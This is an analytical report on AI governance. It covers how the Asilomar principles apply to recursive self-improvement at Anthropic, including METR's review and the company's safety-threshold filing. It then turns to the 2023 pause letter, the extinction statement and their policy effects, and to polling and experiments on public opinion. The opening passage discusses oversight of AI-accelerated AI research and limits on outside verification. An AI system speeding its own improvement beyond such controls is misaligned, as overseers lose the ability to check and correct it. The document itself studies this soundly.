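Most of the principles use "should", but Principle 22 is one of three that use "must": AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Such systems were speculative in 2017, but by late 2026 there was evidence about them from inside a frontier AI company.

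METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that extra computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI. On the simplest reading of those figures, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

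The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI doing that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

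Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days. In early November it warned investors in an amendment to its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in a second amendment, filed on 10 November, it declared that it had. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the second filing, in the safety documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, while calling that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

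Given its own filing, Anthropic would have a weak defence if it argued that principle 22 does not apply because it designed Claude as a general assistant and not as a machine for improving itself. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's measures are strict. The company has a written policy, let outside evaluators see a good deal of private data, and told investors about the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote that threshold itself and decides when its models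 have met it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That motive is reasonable if faster progress is dangerous, but a company protecting a commercial lead would also redact this evidence.

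The principles do not require anyone to publish such evidence. Bill Hibbard noticed a similar gap within weeks of the conference. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he objected that the two principles on transparency cover only the reasons for harm and the use of AI in court decisions. He thought this much too narrow for a technology whose effects people might be unable to perceive.

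Anthropic didn't exist in 2017, so Amodei and Clark can't have broken a promise made on its behalf that year. Amodei had certainly thought about the subject, since he sat on a workshop panel about what could go wrong with human-level AI. Hassabis did sign, and his company has built a modest version of what principle 22 describes. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and improve algorithms. One of its discoveries cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent. Hassabis can also claim to have kept the principle, since Google has a safety framework that covers AI research done by AI and nobody has established how strict the principle requires safety measures to be.

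### Superintelligence for all of humanity

Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the good of everyone rather than one state or organisation. The 2017 signatories said what superintelligence should be for, so they assumed that somebody might build it. Unlike the 2025 statement, the principles did not require developers to wait for scientific agreement or public approval, so an executive who signed in 2017 and refused in 2025 was being consistent.

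The companies' legal forms are one test of their commitment to the common good. Musk founded xAI as a benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status the year before. He gave up one of the few formal duties to consider the public's interests, though this doesn't prove that he abandoned the principle, because an ordinary company can also benefit humanity.

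Anthropic and OpenAI have kept a similar status. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's full name as Anthropic, PBC, which stands for public benefit corporation. However, Mowshowitz finds that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay. Principle 23 covers who gains from superintelligence but not who controls it, so a small group could hold all the power and still claim to act for everybody.

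Every company in the race claims to be developing AI for the benefit of all humanity, as principle 23 asks. OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that human-level AI "benefits all of humanity", is very close to the 2017 wording. A breach would be obvious only if a developer admitted to building superintelligence for its own advantage, which none is likely to do. Hassabis, Musk and almost anyone else can therefore say they have kept the principle.

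### What the principles achieved

On 30 August 2018 California's legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in a resolution that reprinted all 23 of them. The resolution stated the legislature's opinion and placed no duty on AI companies or anyone else, although the Future of Life Institute called it legislation.

The Asilomar principles influenced later lists of AI principles. *AI4People*, a 2018 report by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, used them as one of six sources for five general principles: doing good, avoiding harm, human autonomy, justice and explicability. The next year, an expert group appointed by the European Commission, which included Floridi, drew on that work for its ethics guidelines, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to those guidelines. Asilomar is therefore linked to a binding law, but only weakly, and through ideas that almost every ethics list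 shares, such as safety and human control. The Asilomar list was unusual in covering self-improvement and superintelligence, and neither became a headline principle in *AI4People* or the expert group's guidelines.

Campaigners also used the principles to judge how AI was being developed. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the institute's open letter of March 2023, quoted principle 20, which says people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. The letter complained that this wasn't happening.

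### Whether ethics principles change behaviour

Scholars have been sceptical of such lists of principles. In *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles*, Garbowski (2017) examined the assumptions behind the list and described its signatories as representatives of high-tech companies and leading scholars of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) compared 22 sets of guidelines, including the Asilomar list, and argued that they have no enforcement mechanism, so anyone who departs from them risks a bad reputation at most.

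Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), asked why principles seem to work better in medicine than in AI. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and owe the patient a legal duty. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can discipline them or take away their licence. AI developers have little of this. They mostly owe duties to employers and shareholders, and no professional body can bar them from practising. Lin had noticed part of this problem when he said the field had no cohesive identity.

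Few experiments have directly tested whether ethical principles change people's decisions. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill published one in 2018, using the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. They gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers eleven scenarios involving ethical decisions, and told some participants to consider the code. Those participants answered no differently from the rest.

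That result is discouraging, but it applies only partly to Asilomar. The participants briefly read a code written by others and made hypothetical choices in private. Hassabis and Musk signed a text publicly, and people who had helped write it might feel more bound by it. On the other hand, the heads of AI companies have a large financial stake in their decisions, which the developers in the experiment did not.

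Defenders reply that principles don't need to enforce themselves because others can hold the signatories to them, as in the 2023 letter. This is a sensible account of how a non-binding text might work, and norms operate in a similar way. But it requires wording that lets an outsider recognise a breach, and the 90 percent rule probably made such wording less likely. Of the six principles tested here against the record, only those on corner-cutting, safety and weapons give critics much to use against a particular signatory, and even on these Musk or Hassabis has an answer.

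Precise wording helps, although it may not be enough. Google's 2018 promise not to build weapons was explicit, so when Google dropped it in 2025, journalists could report exactly what the company had given up. Google kept the new version despite the criticism.

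## The 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk

In 2023, two organisations published warnings about AI within ten weeks of each other. The Future of Life Institute's letter, dated 22 March, made a demand that outsiders could check, while the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, released on 30 May, did not. Both came out within six months of ChatGPT's release, and some prominent scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed both. Comparing them is a fair way to see the advantages and disadvantages of making a specific demand, although readers of the second text already knew the first.

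### The two texts

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

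The May text is 22 words long. Its signatories wanted to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, thought a longer statement might obscure its message and that "people might object to small details".

People who would have had to carry out the pause signed the one-sentence statement. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories at launch, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter in March. The Center for AI Safety also lists Microsoft's chief technology officer, two co-founders of xAI and a serving US congressman, Ted Lieu. Nobody from Meta's leadership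 signed, and neither did Elon Musk.

Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer observed that the May sentence hardly had more nuance, but it dropped the call for a pause. He suspected that executives liked a text that made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. That is plausible, although Altman had suggested a constraint two weeks earlier, when he asked senators to consider licensing powerful models. But he had chosen that constraint himself, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, warned that such rules could keep out small competitors.

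An executive who publicly links his own industry to human extinction also takes some risk, because regulators and opponents can quote him for years. The signatures are therefore reasonable evidence that the three men took the danger seriously, though they give little reason to expect that any of them would slow down.

### What happened to the pause

No laboratory announced a pause. Google told developers in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released the first version in December. Anthropic launched Claude 2 in July, but that model was not clearly stronger than GPT-4, so it probably fell outside the request.

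OpenAI's case is less simple. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of a hearing on 16 May 2023, includes Altman's testimony that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He also said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. But he rejected "the frame of the letter". He preferred requiring models to meet safety standards over pausing for a fixed period, and he asked what would happen after the six months. By his account, OpenAI would do part of what the signatories wanted, but for its own reasons, so defenders of the letter can't count that as a success. Critics, however, can't cite OpenAI as a company that immediately trained a bigger model in defiance of the letter.

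Musk signed the letter while setting up a competitor to OpenAI. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported a Nevada business filing that listed him as director of X.AI Corporation, founded on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter. This didn't contradict the letter, which left everyone free to build systems up to the level of GPT-4, though it does look like hypocrisy. xAI's first model, Grok-1, came out that November and scored below GPT-4 on the company's own tests. More damagingly, a pause would have helped Musk by holding the leader in place while he caught up. In Spence's terms, his signature had a negative cost, so it is very weak evidence of how worried he was.

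The organisers say they never expected to get the pause. In an interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark said his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious but feared being called Luddites. He was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in starting that conversation. In another interview from the same time, reposted by AIPressRoom, he conceded that companies were still going full steam ahead and that America had no meaningful regulation.

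Tegmark's account of the letter's real aim is convenient, since he gave it six months later and it names the aim that worked. By then Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was describing the British government's AI summit as the best hope of "slowing down" AI. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called this a subtle reframing of the original goal. People who signed the letter provide better evidence for Tegmark's account.

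### Why the early signatories signed

In *Why They're Worried*, a course paper, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the letter's first signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people: the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions, some through online forms, and spoke to 21 signatories. The sample is small, and people who agreed to talk may differ from those who didn't. It leaves out the many thousands who signed after publication, but it covers the kind of expert whose name gave the letter its authority.

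Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole text. Most also did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in parts of the letter.

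These signatories did agree that AI was moving too fast, and they signed to get someone's attention. Some were thinking of the developers. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down, but admitted this was impossible to know. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, was thinking of governments. He said a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference, but regulators would. Joe Kwon, a researcher, would have been happy with public attention and proposals for regulation even if the moratorium failed.

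Their policy views ranged widely. Perilli wanted OpenAI to open its data and training methods to scrutiny, but not to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, a programming researcher, thought that nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4 and that even a 1 percent chance of extinction was reason enough not to try.

A senator would therefore have been mistaken to read Vardi's signature as support for a six-month pause, or Koppel's as support for only six months. The list conveyed only that many informed people were alarmed. In the cheap-talk models, a biased source can't convey much more than that anyway.

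These signatories also had a very different standard for signing from the safety researchers who refused to sign a superintelligence ban because of its wording. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said he weighed up the text and agreed with it "on average". A long list will mostly contain people who signed on that basis, so its length is a poor measure of support for any particular clause.

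In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, published on 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely and that pranksters or opponents had maliciously added some people's names before the planned release.

### The Senate hearings

Axios credited the letter with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI, and also listed the White House's safety commitments and the rush to regulate in Europe and China. All of this happened after the letter, but also after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which millions of people had tried. To separate the two explanations, we can check whether officials cited the letters and whether they had started work before the letters appeared.

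Tegmark cited Senate hearings as an example of the letter's success. Senator Josh Hawley brought up the letter at the 16 May hearing, in his second round of questions. He described about 1,000 technology leaders, "everybody from Andrew Yang to Elon Musk", calling for a six-month moratorium, and asked each witness whether the leaders were right. Marcus, who had signed, said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally" and would rather pause the mass release of new systems than their training. The Future of Life Institute had sent the subcommittee a memorandum the day before the hearing.

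But the senators' opening remarks suggest that they held the hearing because of ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, began by playing a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. Hawley said they couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Several senators also wanted to avoid repeating Congress's failure to regulate social media. Hawley got a good question from the letter, but the hearing would very probably have taken place without it.

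The case that the May statement changed what senators talked about is stronger. At the first hearing, Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. The subcommittee met again on 25 July, eight weeks after the statement appeared. In the transcript of that hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024)), Blumenthal himself raised "potentially even human extinction" in his opening and noted that many experts besides the three witnesses had mentioned the threat.

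He didn't name the sentence, though it fits his description. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post by someone who had collected quotations on extinction from both hearings, began as a short list but became a partial transcript because the July hearing had so many. The choice of witnesses explains much of the change, since Amodei, Bengio and Russell had all signed the sentence and were likely to discuss it. The sentence may have helped them get invited, but the record doesn't show this.

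### The White House

The White House invited the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss AI risks on 4 May, before the one-sentence statement came out. On 21 July seven companies made eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. On 30 October President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report training runs above a set amount of computing power and directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on watermarking. Both measures resemble items on the March letter's longer list.

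Neither the commitments nor the order mentions the letter or the sentence, and many other people were proposing the same measures. Meta joined the commitments although its leaders had not signed the sentence, so signing was not a prerequisite. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave some credit to a film, telling the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible*, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and found plenty more to worry about.

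The letters were therefore at most part of the background to the White House's actions. Supporters of the letters were unimpressed by the July commitments in any case. Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", and Aguirre told Axios they were "not nearly up to the task".

### Bletchley and Brussels

The clearest official citation came from British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before his government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, he quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts. When the sentence was first published, he had publicly reassured people that the government was looking at the issue carefully, and a week after that he announced the summit.

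Even so, Sunak had been moving in this direction before the sentence appeared. His government had announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models in April. On 24 May he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. The three executives had therefore told Sunak in person roughly what they said publicly six days later. The sentence gave him something authoritative to quote, and probably made the subject safer for a prime minister to raise. The organisers had hoped for this effect. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the online forum post announcing the sentence, expressed the wish to bring extinction risk "further into the overton window".

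European Union officials responded to both texts. In April 2023 a group of European Parliament members negotiating the AI Act answered the March letter with one of their own. They found some of its claims alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention and said they would write rules for it into the Act. They also asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit. In September von der Leyen quoted the May sentence in her annual address to the Parliament.

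The EU began this work well before either text appeared. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, EU governments agreed on a draft that already covered general-purpose AI, so even ChatGPT came too late to explain that decision. It does help to explain why the Parliament wanted much stricter duties in its own draft the following June. The letters may have added to the pressure, but the rules were still in dispute that November, when France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on the most capable models with codes of conduct. The negotiators only agreed on a compromise in December.

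By 2026 little was left of the American measures, while the British and European ones had mostly lasted:

| Measure | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Senate hearings, May and July 2023 | Congress has not passed the licensing system that senators discussed |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No agency enforces them |
| Executive order, October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
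| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Governments held later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with less emphasis on safety; Britain's testing body continues as the AI Security Institute |
| EU AI Act, agreed in December 2023 | In force, with duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 |

The measures that lasted had a statute or a funded institution behind them. Officials in Britain and the EU also cited the letters most plainly, but that is weak evidence that the letters made the measures last. The EU already had a law in progress, and Britain's governing party could set up an institute without help from the opposition. The American order depended on one president, whose successor had campaigned on repealing it.

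### Whether the letters did harm

Some people who worry about AI think the March letter was worse than useless. Zvi Mowshowitz didn't sign it, but he was glad at the time that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says he was wrong to be glad. The letter attracted mockery, and he believes it also weakened the May sentence, which he considers much better.

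Within two months of the letter's release, Senator Hawley, who was sympathetic to it, told witnesses at a Senate hearing that it called for a moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus corrected him, saying that it covered only systems like GPT-5 and supported more research on safe AI. Hostile commentators were unlikely to be more careful than a sympathetic senator. Sriram Krishnan's description of the 2025 text as a "Stop AI" letter suggests that people continued to overstate what such letters asked for.

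Mowshowitz may be right about the years of mockery, but it is harder to show that the letter weakened the one-sentence statement, and he may be wrong about the summer of 2023. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the statement two months after the letter, and officials in London and Brussels quoted it. The letter's demand for a pause may even have helped by making a warning without a demand look moderate. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes a milder one more acceptable to the people in power. But Meyer's article on the statement opens with the March letter and repeats one of the main criticisms of it, so at least some people read the statement with the letter in mind.

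Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, made a related charge. He told Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and that they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a commercial interest in avoiding a pause. His co-founder Mustafa Suleyman signed the one-sentence statement in May, so the letter had not put developers off public warnings altogether, though it may well have put them off supporting a pause.

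AI ethics researchers objected to both texts for a different reason. They held that talk of extinction distracts from harm that companies are already doing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote after the May sentence that people should worry about "real harms" and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The March letter also annoyed her because its first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she had written with Timnit Gebru and others. She and her coauthors responded within days that the letter spread fear and hype about imaginary digital minds. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, data taken without consent and the concentration of power.

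The March signatories did ask about propaganda and lost jobs, and their list of policies included liability and watermarking. Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed cared mainly about present harms. Winfield, for instance, was angry about the treatment of Kenyan content moderators. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also said that the harm AI was already doing must be addressed. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* includes an October 2023 joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, that proposed policies for current and future harms together. Experiments have since found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

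Meyer asked whether signing might take attention from global warming, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier. He said he was always hopeful that people might deal with one of these challenges in time.

These replies are fairly persuasive about the public and lawmakers. Blumenthal and Hawley discussed jobs, elections and privacy at length, Biden's order had sections on discrimination and workers' rights, and the EU's Act bans some harmful uses of existing systems. The replies are less persuasive about Bletchley. Sunak quoted the sentence but not the press release, which offered reassurance about present harms, and his deputy, Oliver Dowden, described the summit as "aimed specifically at frontier AI". Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in a letter to Sunak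 that he had shut out the workers and communities whom AI was already affecting most.

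## Polls and experiments on whether expert warnings move the public

Most Americans agree with the main demand of the 2025 statement when pollsters ask about it, but most already agreed before it appeared. If opinion has shifted since, other news about AI could be the reason. Repeated surveys can measure a shift, but only a randomized experiment, in which some people read a warning and others don't, can isolate the warning's effect.

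### The institute's October 2025 poll

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults, which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and ended more than two weeks before the institute released the statement. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the statement's own definition. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intend to build such systems, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents rated six benefits and six risks as reasons for or against building it. Two thirds thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and two thirds thought possible human extinction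 was a good reason not to.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that when the pollster asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30 percent said it never should be, and 34 percent said it should be only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. The institute adds the two groups together to get 64 percent, which is fair because both would support a prohibition for now, though they disagree about the long run.

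The Future of Life Institute uses its 5 percent figure less fairly. That is the share who wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes them as the only supporters of the status quo, and in the press release by Hardin, Max Tegmark restated the figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But roughly another 11 percent were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which also fairly describes the status quo. The pollster classed a further 16 percent as ambiguous. Tegmark counted both groups as opponents of a race.

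The poll also found that 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, with 12 percent against. An immediate pause until the technology is proven safe had 64 percent support. Respondents rated each approach separately and could support several. Regulating advanced AI the way software is regulated was among the three most popular approaches, ahead of the pause. The United States regulates most software lightly, so some respondents probably endorsed any oversight they were offered. Among people who use AI every day, 39 percent supported unrestricted development.

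### How the wording changes the answer

Independent pollsters have mostly asked a simpler question, whether AI is developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In it, 64 percent said yes. The match with the institute's 64 percent is a coincidence. The question didn't mention superintelligence, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban any of it.

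The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure from February. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives an earlier one, from a regular survey run by the Sentience Institute, a think tank.

| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
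| AP-NORC (Labow), September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Almost none |

The 2026 Pew and AP-NORC surveys found similar shares of respondents answering "too fast", but their results for the other answers differed. Pew had many undecided respondents and AP-NORC had hardly any, which may be why AP-NORC found more people who were content with the pace or wanted it faster. YouGov (2026) used similar wording in May and found that 71 percent answered "too fast".

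Answers to questions about specific policies depend more on wording. After the March 2023 pause letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of Americans supported a pause, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults in April 2023 and found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against. Its question, which was meant to be more neutral, mentioned that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked more generally about slowing AI down and found 72 percent in favour.

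A single phrase is the most likely cause of the widest gap between polls. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves," and 9 percent of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities asked without that description, and 48 percent expected more good than harm.

Agreement also depends on who is asked. Three surveys have quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction word for word. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed American adults within days of the statement's release and estimated that 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. A YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023 found that 70 percent of voters agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed.

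Agreeing with the CAIS statement doesn't mean that people expect extinction. When Elsey and Moss asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was around 1 percent, but half of the public would put it above 15 percent. Rethink Priorities had offered verbal options in April, and only 22 percent thought extinction within 50 years was at least moderately likely. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports that most Americans disagree with the gloomiest claims about AI. People who rejected the CAIS statement often thought other problems were more urgent, and 23 percent of them didn't believe that AI would cause extinction at all, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

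Pollsters can reduce the problem of easy agreement by making people choose. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards won every pairing they appeared in, and the option of no regulation always lost. The institute has a stake in the result and surveyed volunteers from web panels, as its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) explains. Still, the winning option is closer to Stuart Russell's reading of the 2025 statement, as a requirement for adequate safety measures, than to a ban.

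Almost every pollster finds more support than opposition for slowing or regulating AI. How large the majority is, and whether it extends to a ban, depends heavily on the question asked. A campaigner who quotes a single percentage as the public's view of superintelligence overstates the precision of the polls.

### Whether opinion moved after the letters

Comparing results from different pollsters is a poor way to detect changes in public opinion. In November 2022, a Harris-MITRE poll found 82 percent support for government regulation of AI. Monmouth found 55 percent for a federal AI regulator in January 2023, and Rethink Priorities found 70 percent in April. Support therefore seems to surge around the pause letter if the comparison starts in January, but to fall if it starts in November.

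For years, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Both of the 2023 letters appeared between those surveys, but so did GPT-4. In the same period, ChatGPT, which was barely two weeks old in December, became familiar to millions, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers, and the Senate held its first hearings. The letters may have contributed to the rise, but the Pew trend can't show how much.

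The one-sentence statement and the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 together barely changed how much Americans worried about AI. Rethink Priorities ran polls in April and early June, before and after both events, asking how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. In April, 71 percent worried a little at most, and in June 68 percent did. Elsey and Moss put the chance that a random American in June worried more than a random American in April at 52 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The statement had been out for only three or four days by the June poll, but it had already made front pages.

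Pew's polls are again the best series for measuring the effect of the 2025 statement. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026, a difference small enough to be sampling error. The question is about AI in daily life, so it might miss a change in views about superintelligence. Repeating the institute's own question would be a better test.

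Other polls did show opinion shifting. In polls by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. The last rise was the largest in any age group. But young people had started turning against AI before the statement existed, and the question is not about superintelligence. The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast also seems to have grown since 2023, judging by the AIMS and Pew figures, which have similar numbers of undecided people. Three years of new products, lawsuits and data centres could explain that even if the letters had no effect.

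Not every survey shows a shift, even after 2023. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in the two weeks before the 2025 statement. It reported that respondents had mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in its 2022 survey, from before ChatGPT became well known.

Web searches are a rough measure of what people care about unprompted. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news spread of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His case apparently prompted more searches about regulation than the statements signed by hundreds of scientists had.

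Prominent people can also push opinion the other way. In YouGov's survey at the end of May 2026, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats but only 54 percent of Republicans thought so. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that between the two surveys, President Trump cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down. The wider partisan gap may partly reflect differences in the pollsters' methods. If it is real, the bipartisan agreement that the 2025 list of names was meant to display has weakened.

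### Experiments with warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest experiments on this subject, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone wouldn't differ between groups.

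The headlines about existential threats modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had read them gave ratings 0.28 points higher than the control group in the first experiment and 0.25 higher in the third, or about 7 percent of the scale's length. The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

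Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that warnings of existential risk distract people from present harms, as critics of the 2023 letters had feared they would. In the first experiment, people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm slightly higher. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower out of 10, but this drop just missed significance after correction and did not recur in the third experiment. People in every group thought immediate harm was more likely than catastrophe.

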